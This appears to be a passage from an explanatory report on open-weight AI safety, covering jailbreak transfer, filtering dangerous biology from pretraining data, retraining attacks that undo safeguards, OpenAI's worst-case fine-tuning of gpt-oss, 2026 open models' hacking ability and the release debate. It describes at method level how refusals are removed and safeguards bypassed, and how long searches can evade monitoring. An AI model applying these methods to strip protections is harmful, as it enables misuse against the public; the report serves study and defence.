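A jailbreak's strength on one model helped to predict its success on another, and the prediction was generally better when the two models were similar. Angell and colleagues measured similarity by giving both models 10,000 harmless prompts and checking whether their internal states grouped the same prompts together. Among the 380 pairings, none with very similar models showed weak transfer, though some with dissimilar models showed strong transfer. The pattern was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Jailbreaks also transferred better after the researchers trained one model to imitate another's harmless answers,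 which suggests that similarity is a cause of transfer.

A company may therefore see only the last few attempts of a long search, which makes cross-session monitoring less useful. But the experiments used models that were not protected by classifiers, and a jailbreak that transfers to a leading chatbot still has to get past that chatbot's classifiers.

### Leaving out the dangerous knowledge

If anyone can remove a model's refusals, the developer could try to make sure the model has no dangerous information to reveal. The quiz company could do the same by never giving its assistant tonight's answers. If this worked, Wolf and colleagues' theorem would not apply, because it covers only bad behaviour that still has some chance of occurring.

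In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by filtering dual-use biology out of the text that a model learns from in pretraining. Their filter has two stages, because checking hundreds of millions of documents closely would take a lot of computing. The first stage searches each document for suspicious terms, using a list that an AI model drew up from 24,453 scientific documents on relevant subjects. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier sorts the remaining documents into those that contain unwanted knowledge and those that contain ordinary biology. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

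The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained more instructional and specialised material. They trained one on unfiltered text. For a strongly filtered model, they skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the general documents and 9.4% of the later ones. For a more lightly filtered model, they also used the classifier on the later material, so they removed only 5.0% of it.

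The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Scores on these questions can be misleading, because always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also ran a version in which the models evaluated each answer without seeing the others, and the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Those models showed no loss of general ability on tests of other academic subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

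### How the filtered models withstood attack

O'Brien and colleagues next tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the kind of biology papers they had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this throughout, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining within several hundred steps.

One such safeguard is circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. Further training on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology quickly undid circuit breaking, but did not change what the filtered models knew about dangerous biology.

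Still, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' original training data, and each attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, that costs roughly $100, so an attacker could easily afford to train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material would be harder to get. The biology documents they used came from a project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise.

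The filtered models' main weakness is that they can still use knowledge they never learned if someone supplies it in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone with the right scientific abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included that abstract.

Circuit breaking helped here, because it made the models worse at using such passages. Neither defence, nor the two together, survived an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passage:

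| Attack | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on dangerous biology | Resists | Fails | Resists |
| Supplying the answer in the prompt | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Doing both at once | Fails | Fails | Fails |

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it without a model's help. This argument works well for experts but less well for beginners. In GAO's covert tests, the information was already available, but the chatbots still saved time by assembling it into a plan.

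A model that has had dangerous biology filtered out can still use that information if someone supplies it in the prompt. This weakness could be useful for a closed model, because the company could keep the filtered material in a separate database that only vetted scientists could search. With an open-weight model, anyone can supply the papers, including people who intend harm.

The researchers also tried adding false biology documents to the training text, but this worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. When other teams removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime. If so, hacking will probably be harder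 to filter out than virology, because much of it depends on ordinary programming skill.

All of this evidence comes from small models that were weaker than others of their size and had not been trained as chatbots. The same filter may not work on a model that can infer facts it never read.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers that publish weights have usually reported how often the model refuses harmful requests, but refusal rates are little guide to what the model can do once someone removes the refusals. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch.

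The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without making it less capable. For biology, they then trained it on specialist material and taught it to use a web browser better. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the altered model did better than human experts. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

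OpenAI compared the altered model with o3, a closed model it had judged below its threshold for high risk. The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's open-weight R1. Extra training in hacking made little difference. Without hints, neither the altered model nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks.

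The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little to the risk from open-weight models already available, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish it. They also warned against relying only on such comparisons. If each of ten releases scored two points higher than the best existing model, every developer could call its own contribution small, but the releases would together raise the best score by 20 points. A developer therefore also needs an absolute limit on how dangerous a model may be.

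OpenAI filtered some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and halved the amount of data from several biology datasets. But the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced. This suggests that a partial reduction is not enough. The result is consistent with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can learn a fact from half the documents that mention it.

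### Open-weight models in 2026

The comparison with o3 was reassuring because the best models of 2025 were still poor at attacking networks, but that changed in 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the Chinese open-weight model, released in June, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025 were six to ten months behind.

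Its successor, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had held back in April. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises Anthropic's tests, in which GLM-5.3 wrote complete attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could be due to chance. In a harder test on other software, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed every task.

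The safeguards on Z.ai's GLM-5.3 offered little protection. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. Vonk estimates that removing them costs about $1,200. Fasano and colleagues work with Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others have also found the model unusually capable. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though the leading closed models did better.

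On 22 April 2026, researchers from NCITE, a government-funded counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, demonstrated altered models to members of the US Congress behind closed doors. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), the researchers had asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one for a plan to attack a public celebration. The ordinary model refused, while the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. NCITE (2026) quotes Representative Andy Ogles, who was struck that most of the tools were "readily off-the-shelf and easy to access".

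The demonstration showed that such models are easy to get and will answer harmful requests. Nobody in the field had doubted this, and the two altered models in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot had also complied with nearly every request. The demonstration gave much less evidence of how much the models add to what a user could already do. One congressman reported that the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb, but a politician can't tell whether such an answer is right, and the published accounts describe no comparison with what a web search would have found. NCITE gave lawmakers a further demonstration in September.

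### The argument over open release

Much of the research on defences depends on open weights. Qi and colleagues could compare trained and base models token by token, and Orgad and colleagues could find the parameters behind harmful answers, only because Meta and others had published their models. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, wrote in a 2024 report that open weights also reduce the market power of a few large developers, let less wealthy organisations take part in AI research, and let people use a model without sending their data to another company. It warned, however, that direct access to the weights lets people remove safety features.

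Public weights also help defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a recent breach because safeguards prevented leading US models from helping. This is a strong argument for open release, since verified access programmes exclude many legitimate defenders. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, but admitted that it could not control how people used GLM-5.3 after publishing the weights.

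*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay on an online forum, argues that the benefits of releasing these models could outweigh even serious harm from misuse. Its main concern is extremely powerful AI escaping human control, and it suggests that open-weight models could reduce that danger by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of AI. The argument depends on how much more safety research gains from the newest open models than from older, less dangerous ones.

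One reason to limit the release of model weights is that it can't be undone. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how developers should publish the weights of advanced models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* proposes banning models that fail a safety assessment, and enforcing the ban through websites such as Hugging Face and the companies that rent out computers. This could work because many people would have to rent a machine to run a model as large as GLM-5.3. Its 320 billion parameters take up 320 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than an ordinary laptop has.

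A ban still wouldn't stop a state or a wealthy criminal group from running a copy on its own computers, and the United States can't easily enforce its laws against foreign hosts. Tech Policy Press acknowledges this and calls for cooperation with China. Existing rules are also hard to enforce. Hugging Face removed one model marketed for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found that many others without safeguards remained.

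Developers can also delay a release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is little time to fix flaws in software that millions of people use. Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders more time. Security researchers told WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* that companies using the best closed models to find and repair flaws may keep an advantage over attackers with open ones. That advantage shrinks as open models catch up with closed ones.

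In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the question after many serious software flaws came to light in October. Lambert sees the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now repairing software, but expects the surge in newly found flaws to last a long time.

The case for publishing model weights is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. A model that finds a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, who can then fix it. Vaccines against a new virus take much longer to make and distribute than software updates. Dangerous biology also appears easier to filter out of training data than hacking knowledge, so a developer could publish a model that is useful for programming and most other work without much of the most harmful knowledge.
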